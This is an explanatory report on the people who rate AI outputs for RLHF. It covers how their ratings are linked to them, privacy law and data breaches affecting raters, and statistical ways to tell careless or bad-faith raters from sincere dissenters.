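# Protecting the people who rate AI systems while detecting raters who act in bad faith

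## Human ratings of AI systems and what is recorded about the rater

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to continue text and then to give answers that people find useful and safe. Much of that later training relies on human ratings. People read what a model wrote and record which of two answers is better, or whether an answer is false, rude or dangerous. Developers use these judgements to train and test models. Researchers call the people who make them annotators, labelers or crowdworkers. In this report, *rater* means anyone who makes such judgements, including an ordinary user who clicks a thumbs-down in a chat window.

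If a record is kept of who gave each rating, whoever holds it can link all of a person's ratings. This exposes the rater, but it is also the main way to notice that someone has been clicking at random or voting to push a model in some direction. Who keeps the record, and in what form, therefore affects both the rater's privacy and the detection of bad faith.

### From comparisons to a reward model

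The standard way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, raters rank a model's possible answers by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several people ranked the same answers, the developer then merges their judgements, for instance by majority. Next, the developer uses the merged rankings to train a *reward model*, a second model that can score any answer. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that it writes high-scoring answers more often. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and train on the rankings directly, but they need the same ratings.

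In a typical task, the rater sees a prompt and two answers and marks a preference on a scale. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a five-point scale with "tie" in the middle. Early work at the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties, but training used only which answer the rater preferred, not how strongly. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good one. The preferred answer may still be incorrect, since the rater only has to judge it better than the other.

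The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things that people compare in pairs. If the reward model gives answer A the score *a* and answer B the score *b*, the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

With scores of 2 and 1, this comes to 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. Equal scores give 50%. The developer adjusts the reward model over many comparisons until these chances fit the raters' choices.

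The formula has a score for each answer and no term for the rater, so every comparison counts the same whoever gave it. If people who try to judge well would pick A over B nine times in ten, the gap in scores that fits best is 2.2. If half of the comparisons instead come from people who click at random, A wins only 70% of the time and the gap shrinks to 0.85. Random clicking narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it. People who always pick the worse answer would have to supply more than 44% of the comparisons to do that, which is more plausible than it may sound on a narrow topic with few ratings. To correct for either group, a developer has to know which ratings came from the same person, information the formula doesn't use.

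Comparisons are also used to test models. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website, visitors compare answers from two models, and their votes are used to rank the models. ChatGPT has shown users two answers and asked which they prefer, and many other products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users cannot tell from the button whether their clicks train later models or only measure the current ones, and Lambert notes that this varies by product.

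### The path of one rating

Annotation companies such as Scale AI recruit raters and sell their judgements to AI laboratories. Suppose a woman in Manila logs in to one company's website, reads two answers to a question about mortgages, and marks the second as slightly better. To pay her, the company needs an account for her and her payment details, and its servers will normally log the time and her network address. The company can link this rating to every other rating she has given on its site, for any client, and can usually link them all to her name.

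The company then delivers the ratings to the laboratory. Lambert describes a fairly small contract, worth about $500,000, with weekly batches over six weeks. The laboratory expects to discard more data from the early batches than from the later ones because of poor quality. Each row in a batch must contain the prompt, the two answers and the choice. Whether it also contains a label for the rater depends on the contract, and the contracts are private. A row could have the company's permanent number for the worker, a number created only for this client, or no label.

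The type of label determines how far the laboratory can trace a rater. With the permanent number, it can follow the woman in Manila from one contract to the next. With a number made for one client, it can follow her through its own projects but cannot compare her record with a competitor's. With no label, it can see that a batch is poor but must ask the company whose ratings spoiled it, and so depends on a supplier's account of its own workforce. That dependence is uncomfortable because Lambert reports a recurring pattern of data companies failing to deliver what they had promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

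When the rater is a user of the product, the rating reaches the laboratory more directly because the laboratory runs the platform itself. If the user has logged in, the laboratory also holds the account that the rating came from.

Some ratings are published in datasets that other researchers can download. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) distinguishes four levels of detail. Publishers most often release one merged label per item. Others give the split of the vote, such as 70% to 30%. Some publish each rater's labels under a code, and a few add what the raters reported about themselves, such as gender, race or age range. Only releases with individual codes let a reader link one person's ratings.

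The more ratings are linked to a rater's code, the more the code reveals about that person. In a hate-speech dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed, 18 people gave 86,529 labels, about 4,800 each. In a dataset on sentiment, 1,481 people gave 59,240 labels, or 40 each. A rater's 4,800 judgements on hateful language are very useful for checking their consistency, but they also show in fair detail what that person finds offensive.

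Many publishers practise *identity-stripping*, which means removing names, account numbers or pseudonyms from ratings before passing them on or publishing them. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) compares two preference datasets, MultiPref, which includes rater codes, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, which does not. The researchers wanted to estimate how reliable each rater was, so for HelpSteer2 they treated all ratings with the same annotation index as if one rater had given them. The estimated reliabilities still differed a good deal between indexes, and the training method improved results on both datasets, so stripping had left some usable pattern behind. The researchers do not suggest that an index identifies a person, though, and nobody could use one to find and exclude a particular rater.

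A dataset that ties ratings only loosely to raters can still depend on a much stronger link held elsewhere. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, recruited 599 raters through Prolific, a platform that connects researchers with paid participants. Each rater could make only one submission, of six samples, which limited any one person's influence. Enforcing that rule requires a way to recognise returning raters, such as an account or something like it.

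### How little the laboratories publish

Outsiders know the general path a rating takes but hardly any of the details. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on what they disclose. The developers averaged 31% on the twelve questions about how they acquire their data. IBM scored 100%, Google and Meta 33% each, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8%, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI zero.

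Three of those twelve questions concern data that people produce for the developer: where it comes from, what instructions the workers get, and how the developer's suppliers pay and protect them. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the index, lists "Not disclosed" for all three. None of the twelve questions covers whether the developer can link one worker's ratings together, so IBM's perfect score doesn't show whether IBM can.

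The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) states that OpenAI and its vendors create data to improve the models, and that experienced professionals produced examples of real office work. It also states that OpenAI may train on individuals' use of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, if their privacy settings allow it. It does not mention preference comparisons or records about raters.

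According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and the default terms of data contracts often forbid publication. Laboratories now also have models rate other models' answers, and the balance between human and AI ratings is not public. Most of the evidence about links between ratings therefore comes from academic datasets and crowdsourcing platforms, but the best-known models learn from professional workforces, who may behave differently.

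### Anonymity, pseudonymity and unlinkability

People often call ratings "anonymous" when they mean only that no name is attached. Computer scientists who work on privacy use a stricter vocabulary, and Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010), in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, set out a widely used version of it. Their definitions all take the viewpoint of some particular party who is trying to find something out:

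- *Anonymity*: the party cannot sufficiently identify a person within a group of people, the "anonymity set", any of whom might have acted.
- *Unlinkability*: the party cannot sufficiently tell whether two items, such as two messages or two ratings, are related.
- *Pseudonym*: an identifier of a person other than one of the person's real names. *Pseudonymity* is the use of such identifiers.

Pfitzmann and Hansen call the curious party an "attacker" but don't mean it as blame, since what the attacker does may be legal and highly ethical. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013), a guide for engineers, uses a friendlier term, "observer", for a party with at least tacit permission to look. A laboratory's quality-control team and the annotation company are both observers in this sense.

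*Linking* two ratings means knowing that they came from the same rater, with or without knowing who that is. For an observer with no clues, the chance that two ratings share a rater is roughly one divided by the number of raters, or about one in 600 for the 599 raters of *PrivacyAlign*. The ratings stay unlinkable as long as the observer cannot do noticeably better than that.

Removing the codes does not guarantee that a rater's texts can't be linked. Each rater also had to write an explanation of at least twelve words, and a turn of phrase or a recurring spelling mistake can connect two explanations to the same person.

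A rater can be anonymous even when all of her ratings are linked, as when she works under a code that nobody can trace to her. Prabhakaran and colleagues have this in mind when they recommend publishing individual labels "in an anonymous fashion". In stricter terminology, such labels are pseudonymous, and whether the rater is also anonymous depends on what else the observer knows. Pfitzmann and Hansen point out that anonymity weakens as more data accumulates under one pseudonym, and that it rarely recovers, because observers do not forget. They give the example of a bank account number, which is a pseudonym to most people but identifies the customer to the bank. An annotation company's worker number similarly identifies the rater to the company but not to most other people.

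### Five levels of linking

Several arrangements fall between ratings that can't be linked to one another and ratings tied to a verified identity. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) provides an example. Its Community Alignment dataset contains the preferences of 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers could count each person's contributions across the whole project. The median rater made 67 comparisons over 26 conversations, and the busiest completed 249 conversations.

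| Level | What the holder of the data can connect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unlinked | Nothing | HelpSteer2 as published, without rater codes |
| Session-linked | Ratings from one sitting | The six samples in one *PrivacyAlign* submission |
| Project-linked | One rater's work for one dataset or client | A Community Alignment rater's 67 comparisons |
| Platform-linked | All work under one lasting pseudonym, across projects | A worker number that an annotation company keeps for years |
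| Identity-verified | All of that work, plus a checked legal identity | A doctor whose passport and medical licence the company has inspected |

A level describes the information one party holds about the rater, so the same rating can have different levels for different parties. The mortgage rating from Manila might be identity-verified at the annotation company, project-linked at the laboratory and unlinked in a public dataset.

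Pfitzmann and Hansen grade pseudonyms by how widely the holder uses them. Their scale runs from the "transaction pseudonym", which serves for a single transaction, to the "person pseudonym", such as an identity-card number, which stands in for someone's civil identity. A transaction pseudonym used exactly once protects the holder as well as having no label at all. The "relationship pseudonym" falls between these two and gives the holder a different label for each partner. It would suit annotation companies well, because two laboratories that bought ratings from the same person would see two apparently unrelated raters, while each could still follow that person within its own data.

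### What oversight loses without links

Developers collect ratings to find out what their models do and to correct it. *Oversight quality* is how well the ratings serve that purpose. It has five parts, which depend on links to different degrees.

The most obvious part is accuracy, meaning how often the merged judgement is right for a given amount spent on ratings. Ratings can be merged without linking them to raters, since anyone can count unlabelled votes, but giving better raters more weight requires those links. What counts as "right" depends on the raters' role. Coyne argues that raters can extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, supply evidence about some fact, or decide with some authority on behalf of the public. Checking raters against the designers' own answers fits the first role. When raters represent the public, disagreement is to be expected and there may be no correct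 answer to check against. Accuracy is therefore a sensible measure for questions about arithmetic but a doubtful one for questions about taste.

Raters act in bad faith when they rate without trying to judge as asked, whether to earn money without effort or to steer the result. A single rating is almost useless for detecting this, because anybody can make one odd choice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. This does not establish that the new verdicts were better. Nor does inconsistency prove bad faith, since the paper's explanation is that many people have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot. But both applying such a filter and debating its use require knowing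 which ratings came from the same person.

Detecting a bad-faith rater achieves little if the person can return the next morning, so developers also need a way to keep that person out. A session link cannot do this. A platform link can until the person opens a second account, after which only some check on identity will help. Developers may also need to remove bad ratings submitted before the rater was caught. A developer who discovers in June that a rater was cheating can find what the same person submitted in March only if somebody kept the link. Otherwise, the developer can either discard whole batches, including good ratings, or leave the bad ones in.

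The remaining part is keeping honest minority views, which conflicts with the other four. In a dataset on emotions, Prabhakaran and colleagues found that the majority label for disgust agreed very poorly with 27 of the 82 raters. Some of the 27 may have been careless, and others may be disgusted by different things. In the sentiment data, Black raters agreed with the majority label less often than white raters did, on average, so a crude filter on agreement would tend to remove more of them. Linking each rater's ratings helps here too, because someone who can see the whole run can distinguish a person who dissents in a steady, intelligible way from one who clicks at random.

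Detecting a rater who acts in bad faith requires linking that person's ratings to one another, but those links also make raters easier to monitor at work and to identify in published datasets. Someone who guesses at random on two-way questions gets at least five out of six right about 11% of the time, so six answers are too few to tell a guesser from a careful rater with confidence. Over 67 questions, the guesser would get 50 or more right less than once in ten thousand attempts, while a rater who is right 90% of the time would almost always reach that mark. If the same answers are not linked, nobody can tell the two people apart, since careful raters make mistakes too. If the full record is left with the annotation company, the rater is still exposed to the party that controls her pay, and the laboratory has to trust the company's judgment of who is honest.

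## What raters need protection from

The usual argument for hiding who gave a rating is that ratings reveal things about the rater, that the rater can be harmed if the wrong party learns them, and that removing the links between ratings prevents that harm. How well this argument holds depends on who the wrong party is. The public sees ratings only if somebody publishes them. The laboratory sees them routinely, and the annotation company also knows whose bank account to pay. Advertising networks and thieves may hold records that the rater never knew existed.

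### What a rating reveals

Ratings reveal more about a rater when there are many of them on a sensitive subject. A reader could probably guess at the politics or religion of someone with thousands of labels in the hate-speech dataset. On questions about abortion or a current war, a few dozen ratings might be enough. A preference for the shorter of two explanations of compound interest reveals almost nothing about an unnamed rater, and neither do ten ratings about arithmetic.

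Whatever the subject, rating work also leaves records of how long each task took, where the worker was, whether a reviewer accepted the result, and often how it scored for quality. A future client would care far more about these records than about her opinions. She may not mind strangers knowing which poem she liked, but she could lose work if they saw a spreadsheet with "cheating" next to her email address.

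### Leaks from annotation companies

In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI was running projects for Google, Meta and xAI through Google Docs that anyone with the link could read. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some of these documents covered thousands of Scale AI's contractors and listed personal Gmail addresses beside labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". One file was titled "Good and Bad Folks", and others recorded pay disputes and the names of people the company had "mistakenly banned". Visitors could edit some of the documents, so an outsider might have changed a label. Scale AI said that it was investigating and had switched off public sharing.

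This is good evidence that disclosure can harm raters, since the files accused identifiable people of cheating and Scale AI had itself concluded that some of its bans were mistakes. The company could have prevented this harm and still linked each person's ratings by filing the same labels under worker numbers and keeping the list of names elsewhere. A stranger who opened the file would then have learned only that worker 48213 had a poor record. The company had little need for names in quality control, because a lasting number connects a person's ratings just as well as a Gmail address does.

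Between 24 and 30 March 2026, an intruder broke into the systems of Mercor, a company that hires professionals to give feedback on AI models. The intruder got in through LiteLLM, a widely used software tool into which somebody had inserted malware. In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to the affected raters dated 25 June, Mercor confirmed that the intruder had downloaded personal information, and it offered the raters two years of free credit monitoring. Fortune (2026) reports that the hacking group Lapsus$ posted samples of allegedly stolen data, including two videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

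Accounts of the scale of Mercor's data breach differ. Mercor has nearly five million experts and says "only a very limited subset" had sensitive information affected, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. The law firm Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* describes a complaint alleging the theft of about 211 gigabytes of candidate records, some with Social Security numbers, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. Its figures come from public reporting, not from Mercor. The two accounts may be compatible. If one recorded interview is a gigabyte, three terabytes is about 3,000 interviews, or 0.06% of five million people. At one megabyte per candidate, the other records would cover about 200,000 people, or 4%.

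By late April contractors had filed at least seven class actions, as Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal. Meta stopped working with Mercor. Mercor denies the plaintiffs' claims, which also cover how it monitored contractors and what it shared with clients.

The plaintiffs describe material from job interviews and identity checks, so removing rater codes from ratings would not have protected any of them. Annotation companies have a reason to collect this material, because people sell accounts to others the platform would not admit. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found this trade around Scale AI's rating platform, Outlier. But each identity check creates a copy of somebody's passport, and a thief can steal that copy for as long as the company keeps it.

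### The complaints against Outlier

On 27 October 2026, noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale AI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. They concern Outlier, a platform where freelancers write prompts and rank chatbot answers. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb says there are more than 900,000 of these freelancers and names Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among Scale AI's customers. It filed one complaint with the regulator in each of France, Italy and the Netherlands and two with the regulator in Austria, each on behalf of one worker. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, explains that a single lead regulator normally handles cases against a company with a main office in the EU. According to noyb, Scale AI has no such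 office, so the four regulators could reach different conclusions.

noyb objects to the tracking software that runs in a worker's browser, to repeated identity checks, and to Scale AI's silence when workers asked for their data.

EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that the Dutch complaint relies on a recording of one worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026, which showed connections to trackers associated with seven services, including LinkedIn, Google and Fullstory. It also reports that the French complaint alleges that Fullstory, a tool for analysing how people use a website, logged cursor movements and keyboard input. Reuters counted up to 19 trackers in the filings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), and researchers found that the resulting file could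 be turned back into a video of a whole work session. Unless the software masks what is on the screen, such a video would show which answer the worker picked. An outside company could then hold linked ratings from a whole session, even though neither Scale AI nor the laboratory had any reason to share them with it.

There is less dispute about whether the identity checks happened. Workers have to send an identity document and a video of their face to Persona, a verification company, and the complaints describe these checks as invasive and repeated without explanation. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) tells contributors that the company may collect selfies, identity documents and facial measurements when they sign up and "at regular intervals thereafter". Scale AI keeps the verification data for up to two years after a person last uses the service. Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026)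 describes Persona as acting on behalf of the customer that hired it, which would make Scale AI answerable for how often the checks happen. The regulators will mainly have to decide whether the checks were necessary and lawful.

The complaint about access is simpler, because a regulator can check it from the dates on a few messages. According to noyb, Outlier never replied to four workers who requested their own data between December 2025 and May 2026. The GDPR gives a company one month to reply, or three if the request is complicated.

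The complaints draw on a report by DiPLab, a Paris-based research group whose sociologist Thomas Le Bonniec studied the platform for two years. According to a summary that ChatGPT wrote for Hetzscholdt (2026), in *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*, the report is based on about 35 interviews in 13 European countries, the network traffic of 11 workers, and 94 instruction manuals. The traffic recordings can show that trackers ran on those 11 workers' computers, but not how many of the 900,000 had the same experience. They also can't show whether the workers had agreed to the trackers beforehand, a fair point made in the summary.

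Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" in a statement to Reuters on 28 October. It said that it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent, and that its tools verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and make sure people receive the right pay. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

The appeal to consent fits poorly with Scale AI's notice about a separate tool, which on some projects takes a picture of the worker's screen about once a minute and may capture other browser tabs and private notifications. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the notice, dated 19 August 2026, expressly does not rely on consent under the GDPR. The company instead relies on its "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires weighing the business's needs against the worker's rights. Workers start the tool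 themselves and may refuse, but those who refuse cannot do paid sessions on that project. Scale AI deletes ordinary screenshots after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation. According to the notice, automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases because of a single screenshot.

Screenshots and keystroke logs could well help catch a rater who pastes in a chatbot's answers, so Scale AI's stated purposes are plausible. It is much harder to see how advertising trackers that tell LinkedIn or Facebook someone is working on Outlier would help catch anyone. A regulator could accept the screen monitoring and still reject the trackers.

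### What the laboratory can learn

The laboratory has a better claim to information about raters than an advertising network does, because it pays for the ratings and bears the consequences of bad ones. Scale AI has expanded the information it may share with clients. In Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023), as updated in July 2024, the company reserved the right to share what a worker wrote in the client's tasks, as well as personal information to show that it had confirmed the worker's identity. The 2025 policy also allows sharing to match people with projects, and the information may now include name, location, biography, education, qualifications and activity on the platform.

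The policy describes what Scale AI may do, so it doesn't prove that any laboratory receives names alongside ratings. But an Outlier rater can't count on being anonymous to the client. Whether the client needs the rater's name depends on what it wants to check. A laboratory that advertises its medical answers as the work of doctors may reasonably want to see a licence. If it only wants to know whether someone who clicked at random one day came back the next, an ID number created for that client would work just as well.

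The laboratory can harm a paid rater mainly by asking the company to drop her, which it can do without knowing her name. An ordinary user who clicks thumbs-down while logged in faces a different risk, because her rating is stored with a conversation that may cover her health, her marriage or her employer, and that conversation often reveals more about her than the rating does.

### Recognising a rater without a name

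Removing raters' names hides them from the public only if readers cannot work out who they are. In the classic failure, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by some 480,000 subscribers in 2006, with numbers in place of names, for a competition to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, calculated that an attacker who knew a subscriber's ratings of eight films could single out 99% of the records, even if two ratings were wrong and the dates were known only to within two weeks. They then compared the data with public reviews on the film site IMDb and found two people whose records were very unlikely to have matched by chance. Each match exposed films that the person had rated on Netflix but never mentioned in public. Netflix dropped its plans for a second competition in 2010, after a lawsuit.

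Similar arithmetic applies to ratings of AI. Suppose that 3,603 people, the number in Community Alignment, all answer the same two-choice questions, and that 70% of them choose the more popular answer to each. If their choices are independent, two people agree on one question with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, and on all of 20 questions with probability 0.58²⁰, or about one in 54,000. A typical rater therefore has at least a 93% chance of being the only one with her pattern of 20 answers.

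But a unique pattern does not by itself reveal a rater's name. The Netflix attack worked because people also post film ratings on public websites under their own names, and hardly anybody does that with ratings of chatbot answers. Raters on the same project also often see different questions. Insiders are best able to match the patterns, such as the annotation company, which already has each rater's name next to their ratings. Two laboratories that gave the same 20 questions to the same workforce could also compare answers and work out which of their differently labelled raters were the same person.

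Free text is a bigger danger. Anthropic had published interviews, without names, in which scientists described how they use AI. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used ordinary chatbots with web search to look for the research that each interview described. The chatbots found it for six of 24 interviews, which identified the work's authors and in some cases the interviewee.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates the search. It extracts clues to identity from one set of texts, looks for people with similar clues in another, and then has a language model reason about the best candidates. In the most favourable test, it correctly matched 68% of the people, and nine in ten of the matches it proposed were right. The best older method found almost nobody at that level of precision.

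Both papers used much richer text than a rater normally writes. An interview about someone's research is full of clues to their identity, while a twelve-word explanation may have none. But a rater with 300 such explanations under one code has written 3,600 words, and she may well have mentioned her profession, her city or her children. Readers can combine these clues only because the code connects them, so removing the links between ratings does reduce the risk considerably in this case, as the usual argument predicts.

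Demographic fields can also identify people. A questionnaire with six age bands, three genders, seven levels of education and 30 countries has 3,780 possible combinations. With 1,500 raters, many combinations would contain one person or nobody. Someone who knows that a colleague took part, and knows her age and education, could find her row and read all her ratings. Publishers can make this harder by merging countries into regions, dropping rare categories, or adding random noise, which a later section covers.

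### Whether to publish individual labels

Prabhakaran and colleagues want publishers to release each rater's labels under a code, because a merged label hides which groups of people disagreed with it. The codes also let outsiders check the raters. A researcher who suspects that 5% of a dataset came from raters clicking at random can test this only if the labels have codes.

Published preference datasets range from no information about the rater to a great deal. Anthropic's 2022 dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness contains only the preferred and rejected conversations. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that includes survey answers from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, with a code that links the answers to each person's conversations and ratings.

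| Dataset | Code for each rater | Published about each rater |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 comparisons | No | Nothing |
| HelpSteer2 | No | Nothing |
| MultiPref | Yes | Whether the rater counted as an expert |
| PRISM | Yes | Age, gender, religion, ethnicity, education, country and a self-description, among others |

PRISM's participants agreed to take part in this kind of research, and researchers can use the dataset to answer questions that they cannot answer with the other three, such as whether religious and non-religious people want different things from a chatbot. A determined reader would also have the best chance of identifying a rater in PRISM, because all of a rater's demographic fields, words and ratings carry the same code.

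Publishers can release part of their data. To estimate how reliable each rater is, researchers need the codes but no demographic details. They do need those details to compare groups, but a publisher could release only the one or two fields that a study requires. Free-text explanations are risky in both cases, and a publisher could leave them out or give them only to researchers who sign an agreement.

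Publication is also irreversible, which is another reason for caution. A publisher can add omitted codes in a later version, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The Netflix researchers needed structured data and a custom algorithm, while Li used commercial chatbots. Free text published in 2026 will also have to withstand the tools of 2030.

### What European law requires

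The GDPR applies to *personal data*, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable person, but not to anonymous data. Pseudonymised ratings seem to fall in between. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed pseudonymised data in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It passed some to the consultancy Deloitte under codes that only the SRB could match to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, decided that the SRB should have told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte might receive their comments. The case fell under a separate regulation for EU bodies, but that regulation defines personal data in the same words as the GDPR.

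The Court decided that an opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, and that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everybody. If a recipient has no means that it is reasonably likely to use to identify the people concerned, the data may be anonymous for that recipient. But the duty to inform people depends on the position of whoever collected the data, at the time they collected it. The SRB therefore had to tell people about Deloitte even if Deloitte could not have identified any of them.

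A preference between two chatbot answers expresses much less of an opinion than a shareholder's complaint, but a court would probably treat it the same way. If so, one rating can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, just as its level of linking can differ between them. The rating is always personal data for the annotation company, but it may well not be for a laboratory that receives only the choice and a rater number made for that client. It becomes personal data for the laboratory too if the company also sends names or if the rater's explanations identify her. Laboratories have a legal reason to prefer ratings without names, since they escape most of the GDPR's duties if they cannot identify anyone.

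Quality scores are also personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the same court held that an examiner's comments on an exam paper are the candidate's personal data, and a reviewer's verdict on a rater is hard to distinguish from such comments. A rater in Europe can therefore ask to see her score. According to Hetzscholdt's summary, the Outlier workers sent their requests partly to find out whether automated decisions had affected them.

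In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a test like the one in *EDPS v SRB* into the GDPR, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once*, a legal commentary, criticises the package as deregulation at a time when workers' data already moves through systems they cannot see. That description fits raters well, and the proposed test would make it easier for a company that shares coded ratings with several clients to argue that none of those clients holds personal data.

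The EU also has a law specifically for people who work through online platforms, the Platform Work Directive of 2024. It covers work done in the EU wherever the platform has its headquarters, and its rules on data and automated decisions protect freelancers as well as employees. Several of them bear directly on how a company may look for bad faith:

- A platform may not use automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while she is neither working nor offering to work.
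- It may not identify a person by comparing her face or other biometric data with a database of many people. It may still compare a new selfie with the picture that the same person supplied earlier, if the GDPR allows it.
- It has to tell workers which of their actions it monitors automatically, and on what grounds it suspends accounts.
- A human being must take any decision to suspend or close an account. The worker must get written reasons by the day it takes effect, and she can ask for a review, which the platform has to answer within two weeks.

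A company can check that an account hasn't changed hands by comparing two pictures of the same worker. To find one person behind five accounts, it would want to search for her face among all its workers, which the directive's rule on biometric data appears to forbid. Screenshots that capture a private message may also be a problem, and so would any suspension that software imposes by itself. The directive also lets a worker take data about her work with her when she leaves, including ratings and reviews that others have given her.

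EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. A directive binds governments, and a worker generally cannot rely on it in court against a private company until her country has passed such a law. Raters in a country that missed the deadline therefore have only the GDPR until it passes one. The noyb complaints concern events before the deadline and are based on the GDPR.

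A rater in Vienna can therefore complain to a regulator about an American platform, and four authorities now have to answer such complaints. If the woman in Manila works for the same platform, neither European law is likely to protect her. She would have to rely on Philippine law and on the promises in the company's privacy policy, which the company can change.

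## Bad faith, carelessness and honest disagreement

Before a company suspends a rater, it has to decide whether she was cheating, was tired, or disagreed with most people. Bad faith depends on the rater's intent, which the company can't observe. It sees her choices, how long they took, and any explanation she wrote, and six different kinds of rater can produce similar records.

| Case | Bad faith? | Evidence that could reveal it |
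|---|---|---|
| Tired or careless rater, who tries but skims or loses concentration | No | One session, if her answers get worse as it goes on |
| Random clicker, who chooses without reading | Yes | One rating, if it comes too fast; otherwise one session |
| Rater who hands the work to an AI | Usually | One rating, if it includes a telltale text; otherwise a long history or comparison between raters |
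| Colluding group, who agree on answers in advance | Yes | Comparison between raters |
| Rater who is honest except on a chosen subject | Yes | A long history, sorted by subject and compared with other raters |
| Sincere dissenter, who often disagrees with the majority | No | One session shows that she is consistent; a long history and comparison show where she differs |

### Tired raters and random clickers

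When a rater makes a single choice between two answers, only the timing can show that they clicked at random. Two answers of 300 words each take most adults over two minutes to read. A rater who chooses after four seconds hasn't read them, though they may not have needed to if one answer is obviously useless, such as a blank page. But a random clicker who knows about the timer can watch a video in another tab and click after three minutes.

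To distinguish a tired rater from one who clicks at random, the company needs to link each rater's answers within a session. A random clicker gets about half of two-choice questions right from the start. A tired rater might be right 90% of the time in her first hour and 70% in her third. Her average alone would make her look mediocre, but if the company stores the order of her answers, it can keep those from the first hour, drop those from the third, and perhaps suggest a break. It doesn't need her name or any records from previous weeks to do this.

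### The dissenter and the half-guesser

The simplest way to score raters is to count how often they match the consensus. More refined models use agreement to infer each rater's reliability, but the simple count can rank an honest rater below a lazy one.

Take a dissenter who shares the majority's view on 70% of items and holds the opposite view on the other 30%. She reports her own view 90% of the time and slips on the rest. She matches the consensus when she reports a view she shares with the majority, or when she slips on an item where she disagrees:

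0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%

Now take a rater who holds the majority view on everything but guesses on half of the items. On the half he reads, he also reports his view 90% of the time:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%

The half-guesser gets the better score. A company that dropped everyone below 68% would keep him and lose her.

The ranking reverses if the company shows each of them some items twice. The dissenter gives the same answer both times if she reports her view twice or slips twice, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. The half-guesser gives the majority answer 70% of the time, so his two answers match only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. For someone clicking at random, they would match 50% of the time.

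To run this repeat test, the company only needs to know that the same person gave both answers, which a session label can show. It doesn't need the rater's name, her earlier work, a correct answer or other raters to compare her with. A laboratory that received ratings labelled only by session could run the test itself.

Telling the dissenter from the half-guesser takes a fair number of repeats. With 20 repeated items and a pass mark of 15, the dissenter would fail about 14% of the time and the half-guesser would pass about 9% of the time. With 40 repeated items and a pass mark of 29, both error rates fall to between 4% and 5%. But the median rater in Community Alignment made only 67 comparisons, so 40 extra showings would add more than half to her workload.

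The calculation also assumes that the two answers are independent. A rater who remembers her first answer may repeat it, so the two showings should be some distance apart. A lazy rater who always clicks the left-hand answer would pass every time unless the company swapped the sides between showings. More seriously, the test measures only whether a rater answers consistently, so it will pass a chatbot, a person who always favours one politician, or anyone else who steadily applies a rule, even with the intention of cheating.

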